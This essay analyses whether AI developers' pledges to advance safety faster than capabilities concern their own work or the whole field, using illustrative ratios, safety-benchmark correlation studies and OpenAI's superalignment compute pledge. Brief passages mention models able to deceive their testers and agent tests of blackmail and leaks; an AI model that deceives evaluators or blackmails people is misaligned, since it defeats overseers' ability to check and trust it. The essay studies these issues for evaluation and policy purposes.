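# Advancing AI safety faster than capabilities: judging a developer by its own work or by its effect on the field

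## The claim and its missing subject

Some companies that build the most capable AI systems say they want AI safety to advance faster than AI capabilities. In February 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a statement called *Planning for AGI and beyond* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans). OpenAI wrote that "it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases". It did not say whether it meant the ratio for its own research or for the research of all AI developers combined, and those two ratios can move in opposite directions.

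Capabilities progress means gains in what AI systems can do across tasks in general. A model that writes better code counts, and so does a training method that produces an equally good model for less money. Safety progress means getting better at making AI systems behave as intended, detecting when they do not, and limiting the harm they can do. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time.

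Safety progress and capabilities progress are hard to separate. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sorts its research into three areas. "Capabilities" research makes models better at any task, "alignment capabilities" research develops ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" checks whether those methods work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is hard to classify because it makes a model both better behaved and easier to sell. Anthropic concedes that people in the field argue about whether it "really" was safety research, but thinks it was, since later safety methods built on it. OpenAI went further and called it a false dichotomy to talk about safety and capabilities separately. Anyone who wants to compute a ratio between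 the two kinds of progress has to classify this technique, and the result will depend on that choice.

### An idea about the order of technologies

The thinking behind such claims is older than either company. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to human survival. He argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably build any technology that is feasible and profitable. A leaky ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach could wipe out humanity if the banned technology is a nanobot that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence how quickly various technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. So he advised trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that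 reduce the dangers of others. With nanotechnology, defences should be in place before many independent powers can attack. With biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom's version of differential technological development is more complicated than "safety good, capabilities bad". He counted developments that help offence and defence equally as neutral, unless responsible countries make them, in which case they are useful because those countries pull further ahead of their potential enemies. An AI developer that regards itself as the responsible one can use that exception to justify advancing capabilities and safety together. Bostrom also listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because he thought humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that,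 once it existed, it could help with the other risks. Accepting differential technological development therefore does not commit anyone to slowing AI down without a further judgement about which technologies protect people from which others.

Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues restated the idea in *Differential technology development* (2022) for people who fund and regulate research. Their model case was low-emission energy, where the early arrival of one set of technologies reduces the harm from another. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, reproduces the principle in a book chapter with the same main title: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." He then distinguishes three kinds of helpful technology. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does to a power plant. Defensive technologies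 reduce the danger without changing the underlying technology (his examples are seat belts and airbags). Substitutes do the same job with less risk, like solar power in place of coal.

All of this is about the order in which a whole civilisation gets its technologies. Sandberg imagines a history in which people had vaccines before they began long sea voyages, which he thinks would have prevented the great pandemics in the New World. His example does not depend on how any one shipyard or physician divided its efforts. The names that Sandbrink's team tried out also fit this reading. In their announcement of the differential technology development preprint, they mention "responsible innovation sequencing" as a leading alternative, and the peer-reviewed version was published as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), with the same emphasis on timing across a portfolio of technologies. The physicist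 and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) makes the subject explicit when he describes the idea in terms of what "humanity" should do.

Writers in this tradition often look to governments when they discuss AI policy. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes that an international project hold a monopoly on large training runs aimed at the most dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research. Governments would also pay for AI that helps with forecasting, policy analysis or negotiation. This proposal complicates the simple fraction, because a system that forecasts well is a gain in capabilities but is classed here as a protective technology.

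A single company has some place in the scheme. The October 2022 version of *Differential technology development* addressed "governments and other relevant actors", and its list of possible users includes research funders, regulators and corporate social responsibility programmes. Sandberg also allows for a small-scale version inside one project. He notes that safety features added late often do little, and gives the example of the locks against unauthorised use on American nuclear weapons, which the armed forces resented and were slow to put into practice. But this is still a point about order, and a company's internal balance matters to the original idea only through its effect on the order in which technologies arrive in the wider world. If a firm spent nine tenths of its budget on vaccines and the rest on biological weapons, and a weapon was ready first, Bostrom would have no reason to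 be pleased with how the firm had divided its budget.

Bostrom seems to have noticed the gap. When he introduces the idea, he says that "we" have the power to affect the rate of development, and adds in brackets that the extent of the power depends on how we define "we". Humanity as a whole could in principle choose a sequence, but one AI company can choose only what it works on and what it releases, and the sequence also depends on what everyone else does.

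### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote

The paragraph around OpenAI's sentence is mostly about OpenAI. It appears under near-term work, in a passage on making the company's own models "increasingly aligned and steerable". Just before the sentence about the ratio, OpenAI says that "we" often have to make progress on safety and capabilities together, and that "our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models". The sentence about the ratio then begins with "That said". Read in sequence, these sentences set a condition on OpenAI's own practice. It may work on both at once provided that safety gets a growing share of the progress.

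The grammar, however, suggests that the ratio describes the whole field. When OpenAI describes its own intentions in this statement, it tends to write "we want" or "our plan". It uses "it's important that" for things it hopes will be true of the wider world, such as society agreeing on the limits of AI use, "efforts like ours" submitting to audits, and major governments having insight into large training runs. It also uses "it's important that" for the ratio. Elsewhere the company raises concerns that go beyond the balance inside one firm. It worries about "accelerating an unsafe race" and expects that coordination among AGI efforts to slow down at critical moments will matter.

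The immediate context suggests that the sentence is about OpenAI's own work, but the phrasing and the purpose of the statement suggest that it is about the field. It is quite possible that whoever drafted it never separated the two, so I would not try to settle the question by reading the sentence more closely.

It is easier to tell whether Anthropic's text is about its own work or the whole field, because the company gave reasons. Its stated goal is to "differentially accelerate this safety work", which taken alone sounds like a plan for Anthropic's own research. "This" refers to a list of research directions the company was then pursuing, including mechanistic interpretability (working out from a model's internals how it computes its answers). But Anthropic also says that it generally does not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities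 progress". That reason only makes sense if "the rate" includes other developers' progress, since Anthropic can still build on results it keeps secret.

The same is true of Anthropic's account of its first Claude model. The company says that it trained the model in the spring of 2022, chose to use it for safety research before any public deployment, and began deploying it once the gap between it and the public state of the art had narrowed. Here Anthropic is comparing its model with what other developers had already released. It also says that safety-motivated research must not accelerate the deployment of dangerous technologies, though it weighs this against its belief that some safety work needs frontier models.

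Both companies still had these passages on their websites in mid-2026, OpenAI in June and Anthropic in July. This is only weak evidence about current policy, because a company can leave an old page up for years without consulting it.

### Two readings

The firm-level reading of the claim is about the ratio of safety to capabilities progress in one developer's own work. The field-level reading is about how that developer changes this ratio across all developers.

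The field-level definition needs the word "changes". The ratio for the whole field might rise because universities and rival companies did a lot of safety research, even if the developer contributed nothing or made matters worse. It would be strange to give the developer credit for that rise. So the field-level reading has to compare what the field did with what it would have done if the developer had not existed or had acted otherwise.

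Critics used this standard from the start. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, responded to the 2023 statement by comparing OpenAI to an oil company with an excellent climate policy for some later date. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* sets out his complaint that each advance uses up time that alignment researchers (people working on how to make AI do what its developers intend) would otherwise have had. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from around 2043 to 2031, which would leave those researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, and the revised forecast can't show how much of the change OpenAI caused. His complaint is about the time left for alignment researchers everywhere, so it would still apply if OpenAI had doubled its own safety staff.

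A developer that never says whether it means its own work or its effect on the field can answer criticism of one by defending the other. When critics ask whether it is speeding up a race, it can point to its safety research. When they ask why its own capabilities work is so large, it can say that the field is better off with it than without it. Either answer might be true, but it wouldn't address what the critics asked.

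### Three meanings of "faster"

Even when it is clear whose progress is being compared, "safety should advance faster than capabilities" can mean three things. The first is that the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress rises from one period to the next, which is what OpenAI wrote. The second is that safety has the higher growth rate. The third is that each safety method arrives before the capability that needs it, which is closest to Bostrom's view.

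Some invented numbers show how much these differ. Suppose we could score safety and capabilities on two scales, both starting at 100. Capabilities grow by 10% a year. Safety gains 1 point in the first year, 2 in the second, 3 in the third, and so on.

| Year | Safety gain | Capabilities gain | Ratio of gains | Safety growth | Capabilities growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.0% | 10% |
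| 2 | 2 | 11.0 | 0.18 | 2.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 14.6 | 0.34 | 4.5% | 10% |
| 8 | 8 | 19.5 | 0.41 | 6.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 23.6 | 0.42 | 6.9% | 10% |

The ratio rises every year and more than quadruples over the decade. A developer with this record could truthfully say that it had done what OpenAI called important. Yet the safety score rises by less than the capabilities score every year, so the gap between them keeps widening.

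Suppose models become able to deceive the people who test them at a capabilities score of 200, and reliably detecting that deception requires a safety score of 150. Capabilities pass 200 during year eight, but safety doesn't pass 150 until year ten. For about two years, models can deceive their testers and there is no dependable way to catch them, even though the ratio improves the whole time.

The ratio of gains can also fall when safety is growing faster than capabilities. If safety starts at 10 and climbs to 14 and then 17.5, it grows by 40% and then 25%, while capabilities grow by 10% each time. Yet the ratio falls from 0.40 to about 0.32. A developer that finished the detection method early and then cut back its safety work would also have a falling ratio, even though it got the order right. Growth rates also depend on where the scale starts, and nobody knows what a safety score of zero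 would be.

Writers have long shifted between these meanings. In 2002 Bostrom wrote of both the rate and the sequence of development. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in the forum essay *Differential technological development*, recommends attention to "relative speed". Anthropic's phrase "differentially accelerate" also refers to speed. But speed surely matters because it affects the order of arrival. Sandberg makes the AI case in terms of order, saying that disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before there is a method of ensuring its safety.

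Order also depends on the absolute pace, which a ratio leaves out. If both kinds of progress slow by half, the ratio stays the same, but institutions that work at their own speed get twice as long to prepare. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of when to restrain a risky technology, reports that the wish to "buy time" for protective measures is quite widespread among frontier AI labs. The paper describes how to include such measures in its model by having a harmful technology become safe at some rate. That rate can fall as the technology spreads, because large-scale harms are harder to mitigate. If it does fall, a delay while the technology is still at small scale is worth more than the same delay later.

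A single developer can act on this for its own systems by holding a model back until the safeguards are ready. But if a rival releases a comparable model without safeguards in the meantime, the world still gets the capabilities first, even though the developer did its own work in the right order.

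## Judging a developer by its own ratio of safety to capabilities

On the firm-level reading, an accountant could try to check a developer's claim that it advances safety faster than capabilities. The accountant would choose a period, sort the developer's work into safety and capabilities, choose a unit for measuring both, and divide the safety total by the capabilities total to get the developer's own ratio. Each of the first three steps can change the result, and some choices can turn a rising ratio into a falling one.

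The period over which the ratio is measured matters because safety and capabilities work may peak at different times. A large training run might occupy most of a developer's chips for a quarter, and safety testing might be concentrated in the weeks before a release, so a quarterly ratio would swing with scheduling. Measuring over a year smooths out these swings. Measuring over a model generation would match the work more closely to the product, but generations overlap and differ in length, which makes developers hard to compare.

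### People, chips and money

Suppose a developer has already sorted its work into safety and capabilities. To keep the sums simple, assume that a researcher and a unit of computing power each cost $1 million a year.

| Measure | Safety, year 1 | Capabilities, year 1 | Ratio, year 1 | Safety, year 2 | Capabilities, year 2 | Ratio, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 30 | 150 | 0.20 | 60 | 240 | 0.25 |
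| Computing power (units) | 5 | 95 | 0.05 | 12 | 388 | 0.03 |
| Money ($ million) | 35 | 245 | 0.14 | 72 | 628 | 0.11 |

The developer could correctly announce that its ratio for people had risen by a quarter, and a critic could correctly reply that its ratio for chips had fallen by about two fifths. The ratio for money also falls, because chips take up most of the budget in the second year. Which input matters most depends on the research. A group that works on theory needs few chips, but a group that tests safety methods on large models needs many, and hiring more people for it achieves little if they have to wait for computing time.

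All of these are inputs, whereas progress is an output. A developer can double its safety staff and learn nothing. Inputs are easier to compare because spending on safety and on capabilities can both be counted in dollars, while outputs have no common unit. The two kinds of output are also not equally easy to measure. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls safety "often contextual, harder to measure" than capabilities such as solving maths problems.

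Counting papers doesn't help much in measuring progress, because a team can split one finding into three papers. Measuring how models behave is closer to what people care about, but the trend can then depend on the choice of scale. Suppose a developer's models comply with 8% of dangerous requests at first, 4% a year later and 2% the year after, while capabilities improve by the same amount each year. In percentage points, safety progress falls from 4 in the first year to 2 in the second, so the developer's ratio of safety to capabilities halves. If progress is instead measured as the proportional drop in compliance, it is 50% in both years, and the ratio stays the same.

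A developer's ratio can also be calculated either as an average over all its work so far or for its newest work alone. Suppose a developer has done 20 units of safety work and 200 of capabilities work, an average of 0.10. It does 40 units of safety work and 100 of capabilities work the next year, then 30 and 100 the year after. The ratio for the newest work falls from 0.40 to 0.30, but the average rises from 0.20 to about 0.23. New work raises the average whenever its ratio is above the old average, which is easy to achieve for a developer that started with almost no safety work. The newest ratio is the better guide to what a developer is doing now. The average is still somewhat useful if old safety methods work on new models, because then the methods already developed matter too.

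### Where to put human-feedback training

Sorting research into safety and capabilities is the step that most weakens the ratio. Two of Anthropic's three research areas are fairly easy to place. Its "capabilities" area includes making language models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning algorithms. "Alignment science" includes interpretability and red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its faults. The middle area, "alignment capabilities", is harder to place. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, Constitutional AI (which replaces some of the human feedback with feedback from an AI system) and debate between AI systems. Anthropic says that such techniques are often economically valuable, though they do not have to be.

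Besides pointing to the later methods that built on human-feedback training, Anthropic gives two other reasons for counting it as safety research. It says this training makes models more honest and easier to correct, so they can help with alignment research. It also hopes that other developers will invest more in safety once they see that alignment work makes models more valuable. The second reason concerns the rest of the field, so it doesn't belong in a ratio that covers only Anthropic's own work.

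Both reasons depend on classifying research by what it leads to, and that rule is too broad. Anthropic also says that its capabilities work produces the models its alignment researchers study. If everything that later safety work depends on is safety work, then training a bigger model is safety work, and almost nothing counts as capabilities work. The opposite rule, that anything that helps sell a model is capabilities work, also fails. Under that rule, a filter against dangerous requests would stop counting as safety work if a bank required one. A developer's own ratio does not depend on whether human-feedback training sped up other developers.

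A lazier method is to count everything the safety team does as safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this "safety by association" in *Safetywashing*, a study of safety tests for AI models. They complain that research by safety teams or famous safety researchers is often labelled as safety research by default, even when it is close to an ordinary capabilities paper.

Suppose a developer has the following numbers of researchers, and its human-feedback project, which mixes safety and capabilities work, is growing fast.

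| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 20 | 20 |
| Human-feedback training | 10 | 40 |
| Capabilities only | 100 | 120 |
| Ratio if human-feedback training is safety | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Ratio if human-feedback training is capabilities | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Counting that one project as capabilities work instead of safety work turns a large rise in the ratio into a fall. The project could be split between the two, but then people would have to agree on the split. With these numbers, the ratio rises if more than about 29% of the project is safety work and falls if the share is smaller. Nobody can say whether a researcher who teaches a model to follow instructions spends 25% or 35% of the day on safety.

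The developer could instead fix its sorting rule before the period begins and publish the ratio both ways, with the mixed project counted as safety and as capabilities. A trend that appears in both versions is informative. If the safety-only staff had also grown, from 20 to 35, the ratio would have risen either way. But this method fails if safety and capabilities work can't be separated into projects. OpenAI says it wants to learn how to optimise safety and capability "under a unified objective", and a single training run that did so would not fit wholly into either category.

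### Safety scores that rise with capability

Testing a developer's finished models instead of classifying its projects still requires deciding which tests measure safety and which measure capabilities. In 2024, Ren and colleagues checked whether popular safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) measured anything other than general capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for passing off capability improvements as safety advances.

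They first gave each model a capabilities score. They took the models' results on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put them all on the same scale. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these results that varies most between models, and used that sum as the score. For the 26 chat models in the study, it accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. For each safety benchmark, they then ranked the models by capabilities score and by safety result, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the order is identical, about zero if the rankings are unrelated, and −100% if one reverses the other.

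For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. In these results, a higher score always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Not repeating common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
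| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

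Around half of the safety benchmarks correlate closely with capability. If a developer measures its safety progress with one of those, a bigger model raises both the safety and capabilities sides of the ratio, and the developer gets credit for safety work it never did. On the weapons test, by contrast, a model that knows more scores worse, so a developer could do real safety work and still see its score drop.

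Small choices of metric can have the same effect. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model with 60% confidence that is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one with 95% confidence that is right 95% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure of error in probabilities, adds a term that shrinks as accuracy improves, so in a simple right-or-wrong version the first model gets 0.24 and the second about 0.05 (lower is better). Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure that leaves out the extra term.

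The safety gains could still be real despite these correlations. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties will probably keep improving with scale, and conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that scale won't fix. They also use the MT-Bench result to argue against treating the satisfaction of human preferences as a distinct kind of safety research, since people prefer smarter assistants. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but weaker evidence about human-feedback training, which may change behaviour that MT-Bench doesn't test.

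*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held for models from before and after October 2024. Tests of refusing harmful requests were an exception. Models that did well on them tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which a model fails by turning down harmless requests. A developer could therefore raise one safety score and lower another by making its model refuse more often.

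Other results suggest that more capable models aren't necessarily safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of models' unsafe tendencies in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer. The paper uses that rating to measure general capability, but Ren and colleagues had tested the same leaderboard as a measure of alignment, so even researchers who study this problem classify the same test differently.

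Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Models with higher knowledge scores were better at completing tasks (a correlation of 0.60 across 20 models). They were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44 across 21 models), but that correlation weakened to −0.16 when the panel grew to 40, and the samples are too small to support firm conclusions. The more useful finding for comparing developers is that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety from one developer to another, so safety seems to depend on something besides capability. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents carrying out tasks, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models on the headline score.

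Safety tests don't add up to one quantity, even after excluding those that mostly measure capability. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from Ren's team to compare the benchmarks that had looked distinct from capability. Many had very low correlations with one another, though three jailbreak tests agreed closely. If a developer's new model resists jailbreaks better but flatters users more, whether its total safety score rises depends on how much weight each test gets.

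A developer can better isolate progress on a single property by applying a safety method to one model and comparing the model's behaviour before and after. This keeps general capability roughly fixed, as long as the method itself doesn't change it. Ren and colleagues doubt that norms like this last. They note that early researchers on robustness to corrupted images proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but later work drifted away from them.

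### The superalignment pledge

Because these outputs are so hard to measure, a promise about inputs looks attractive. The obvious example is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), which announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It called the new team its chief bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute.

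Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Leike had resigned in May 2024 and written that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said that it never got anything close to 20%. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. In 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew.

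The evidence that the team did not get a fifth of the computing power is strong, even though Kahn's sources were anonymous. It is a little harder to say whether OpenAI broke the pledge as written. One source said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. The four years run until July 2027, and work by other teams could count towards the pledge. After Leike left, OpenAI's leaders described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theory about future ones. An auditor would have to decide whether such testing counts towards a pledge about superintelligence.

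OpenAI could even have kept the promise in full while its ratio of safety to capabilities fell. The 20% applied to computing power "secured to date", a fixed amount. If this was 100 units, and the company went on to use 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over the four years, the pledge would come to 20 units out of 1,500, or about 1.3%. If OpenAI spread the 20 units evenly, the share would drop from 5% in the first year to 0.6% in the last. A company's promise about inputs needs a schedule, a list of the work that counts, and a denominator that grows with the company.

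### What the own ratio is good for

The pledge left some details unsettled, but it included a number, so people inside OpenAI could say that their team had not received what the company promised. This kind of accountability is the best argument for the firm-level reading. A developer decides whom it hires and what runs on its chips, so it can't blame a rival for the result, and nobody has to guess what the rest of the industry would have done otherwise. An auditor with access to payroll and computing logs could check the inputs and reclassify a sample of projects to test the developer's labels. Without such an audit, Kahn had to rely on people who feared losing their jobs or their equity in the company.

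A developer's ratio of safety to capabilities work leaves out scale. A developer with 10 safety researchers and 50 capabilities researchers has the same ratio as one with 1,000 and 5,000, although the second may do far more to bring dangerous systems closer. The ratio also depends on which researchers count as part of the firm. A developer could raise its ratio sharply by moving its capabilities researchers into a separate company and buying the resulting models, even though the same people would still be doing the same work.

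At the extreme, three people who do only safety research have a capabilities total of zero, so their ratio is infinite (strictly, undefined) and they score better than any frontier developer could. But if they never publish and no developer uses their methods, AI systems are as dangerous as they would have been without them.

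## Judging a developer by its effect on the whole field

On the field-level reading, a developer's credit depends on its marginal effect, which is the difference between what the field does with the developer and what it would have done without it (the baseline). Three safety researchers who publish nothing and influence nobody therefore get no credit, however good their own ratio looks. Nobody can observe the baseline.

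People who evaluate public spending have the same problem. Research for the UK government (2023) on housing support defines "additionality" as the extent to which an intervention makes something happen at all, on a larger scale or earlier. A grant gets no credit for a house that the builder would have put up anyway at the same time. Forest Research (2011), the British forestry research agency, applies the idea to carbon savings and notes that this requires a "business as usual" baseline. The UK government's *ICF KPI 6 methodology*, a method for estimating the emissions saved by British climate aid, first sets out what would have happened without the aid. For energy efficiency programmes, it then corrects for the rebound effect, in which people who need less fuel to heat a room heat it more.

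Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, writing that society "should aim for a high ratio" of safeguards progress to capabilities progress. They were clearly referring to society's ratio, whereas OpenAI's sentence doesn't make clear whose ratio it means. They were advising governments and foundations, and they worried that public money might pay for work that companies would have done anyway. Companies have a reason to do some of this work themselves, since a model that does what its developer intends is also more useful.

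### Adding up a developer's effect

The marginal effect has a safety part and a capabilities part.

> Added safety = own safety work − displaced safety work + safety spillover
>
> Added capabilities = own capabilities work − displaced capabilities work + race effect

Displaced work is work by the developer that others would have done anyway in the same period, and displacement is the share of the developer's work that is displaced. Safety spillover is extra safety progress that others make because of the developer's research, example or advocacy. The race effect is extra capabilities progress that rivals make in response to the developer.

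Displacement can happen in two ways. A rival may reach the same result independently, so the field still learns it only once. Or the developer may hire people and buy chips that rivals would have used, so the rivals do less. So if a developer says that others would have done 32 of its 40 units of capabilities work, its rivals must be either repeating those units or doing 32 fewer of their own. Heavy displacement is hard to believe if the rivals have lost no staff or chips to the developer and are working on different things.

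The amount of displacement also depends on the period measured. Suppose a developer makes an advance this year that its rivals would have made next year. If we count only this year, the developer has displaced none of its rivals' work, but if we count both years, it has displaced an equal advance by them. It then seems to have added nothing, even though everyone had the capability a year early. Any figure for displacement should therefore come with the period it covers, and a long period can hide a large change in timing.

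Safety work can also advance capabilities. Guest and colleagues point out that a safer model is more useful, which brings in revenue for the next training run and may persuade other companies to invest. Published safety findings can also help people build stronger models. Guest and colleagues suspect that such accidental help is small, since so many people are already trying to build stronger models on purpose. A developer could even slow the race if its example persuades rivals to hold back.

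Spillover is the vaguest term in the sum, but leaving it out would be a mistake. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue that safety research should not have to show a direct link to one particular failure. They draw on the study of accidents in complex systems, where indirect factors such as safety culture, pressure from competitors and the cost of safety features often contribute. A developer that makes a safeguard cheap enough for everyone to install has changed one of these factors, even if its own models were already safe.

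### The break-even rule

Suppose that without the developer the field would make S units of safety progress and C units of capabilities progress a year, and that the developer adds s and c. The field's ratio rises if

> (S + s) / (C + c) > S / C

Multiplying both sides by C(C + c), which is positive, gives SC + sC > SC + Sc. Subtracting SC leaves sC > Sc. If c is positive, we can divide both sides by C and c, which gives

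> s / c > S / C

When a developer adds to the field's capabilities, the field's ratio of safety to capabilities rises only if added safety divided by added capabilities exceeds the baseline ratio. If the baseline ratio is 0.10, each added unit of capabilities has to come with more than a tenth of a unit of added safety. If the developer adds no capabilities, any added safety raises the ratio. If it slows the field down, so that added capabilities are negative, the ratio rises unless safety shrinks by at least as large a proportion as capabilities.

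A developer that is judged by whether it raises the field's ratio of safety to capabilities work faces a lower bar when that ratio is already low. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum essay, gives a rough head count from a few years ago of 300 full-time technical safety researchers and at least 100,000 people working on machine learning, a ratio of about 0.003. Against that baseline, a developer could add one unit of safety for every hundred units of capabilities and still raise the field's ratio. The count is a poor guide to the frontier, because most people in machine learning never work on a frontier model. But it does show that when everyone else neglects safety, a developer can pass by neglecting it slightly less than average.

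### Lab A and Lab B

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Without either lab, the field makes 10 units of safety progress and 100 of capabilities progress a year, a ratio of 0.10. Lab A does 6 units of safety work and 40 of capabilities work, a ratio of 0.15. Lab B does 2 units of safety work and 40 of capabilities work, a ratio of 0.05. Each lab joins the field without the other. Except in the last row of the table, nobody else would have done the labs' safety work. No row includes safety spillover.

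| Case | Added safety | Added capabilities | Field's safety / capabilities | Field's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab exists | 0 | 0 | 10 / 100 | 0.100 |
| Lab A, 80% of capabilities work displaced | 6 | 8 | 16 / 108 | 0.148 |
| Lab A, no displacement, rivals add 40 | 6 | 80 | 16 / 180 | 0.089 |
| Lab B, 90% of capabilities work displaced | 2 | 4 | 12 / 104 | 0.115 |
| Lab B, 50% of capabilities work displaced | 2 | 20 | 12 / 120 | 0.100 |
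| Lab B, 90% of all its work displaced | 0.2 | 4 | 10.2 / 104 | 0.098 |

Lab A has a better ratio than the field, but it raises the field's ratio only in the first case, where others would have done most of its capabilities work anyway. In the second case, nobody else would have done that work, and rivals respond by doing another 40 units. The field's ratio drops to 0.089, although Lab A's staff, budget and research output are the same in both cases. Its 6 units of safety offset up to 60 units of added capabilities, so with no displacement, the field's ratio falls only if the race effect exceeds 20 units.

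Lab B's ratio is half the field's, but it still raises the field's ratio if others would have done 90% of its capabilities work. A developer that mostly pushes capabilities can therefore claim differential progress. It can admit that it does twenty times as much capabilities work as safety work, then argue that nearly all of the capabilities work would have happened without it and that the safety research would not. No one could refute this from its payroll or computing logs, since the argument is about what other companies would have done.

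Lab B's 2 units of safety can offset 20 units of capabilities, half of what it produces, so its break-even displacement is 50%. At 60% displacement Lab B helps a little, and at 40% it does harm. The break-even figure rises if Lab B's work makes rivals speed up. Even at 90% displacement, rivals would cancel the gain by adding only 16 units in response. The rivals who could have done Lab B's work anyway are also the best able to respond to it, so a developer that argues for high displacement should explain why it expects them not to speed up. The argument is also harder to accept when several labs make it about one another.

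In the last row of the table, others would have done 90% of everything Lab B does, so its contributions to safety and capabilities shrink by the same factor and their ratio is still 0.05. When displacement is equal on both sides and there is no race effect or spillover, a developer raises the field's ratio only if its own ratio is above the baseline, so the two readings agree about whether it beats the field. For Lab B to raise the field's ratio, the share of its safety work that others would not have done must be more than twice the corresponding share of its capabilities work.

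A developer might have good reasons to expect such a difference, since companies have strong commercial reasons to improve capabilities and weaker ones to study dangers that would mostly fall on other people. But the difference varies with the kind of safety work. Another forum essay, *When is AI safety research harmful?*, suggests that highly theoretical safety research plausibly wouldn't happen otherwise, while empirical research has a smaller counterfactual effect. If a developer counts human-feedback training as safety work in its own ratio, it should also accept that rivals would have done much of it for commercial reasons.

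### When every firm improves and the field gets worse

The field's ratio does not have to rise even if every developer raises its own, as another set of illustrative numbers shows.

| | Year 1, safety / capabilities | Ratio | Year 2, safety / capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firm | 20 / 80 | 0.250 | 24 / 90 | 0.267 |
| Careless firm | 2 / 40 | 0.050 | 12 / 200 | 0.060 |
| Both together | 22 / 120 | 0.183 | 36 / 290 | 0.124 |

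Both firms improve, and the careless firm does six times as much safety work as before, yet the field's ratio falls by about a third. The field's ratio is an average of the firms' ratios, weighted by how much capabilities work each one does. The careful firm does two thirds of that work in the first year but less than a third in the second. As the careless firm grows, the average moves towards its ratio. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The reverse can also happen. If the careful firm grew to 72/300 and the careless one slipped to 1.8/40, both firms' ratios would fall but the field's would rise from 0.183 to 0.217.

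*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases P(doom)* describes how such a shift could happen. It assumes that, without regulation, safety research is optional. Cautious labs adopt the new safeguards and slow down, while reckless labs ignore them and pull ahead. Labs with better models also improve faster, so the reckless labs' lead grows. The argument depends on safeguards slowing a lab down. If they instead make its products easier to sell, as Anthropic hopes, cautious labs could gain ground, and the field's ratio could improve without any single lab becoming more careful.

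The totals alone don't show how either firm affected the field. If the careless firm expanded because investors had always meant to fund it, the careful firm is not responsible for the fall. But some of those extra 160 units count toward the careful firm's race effect if the careless firm expanded because the careful firm had released an impressive model. Someone judging the careful firm has to decide which explanation is right, and can't do so from the firm's own ratio of 0.267.

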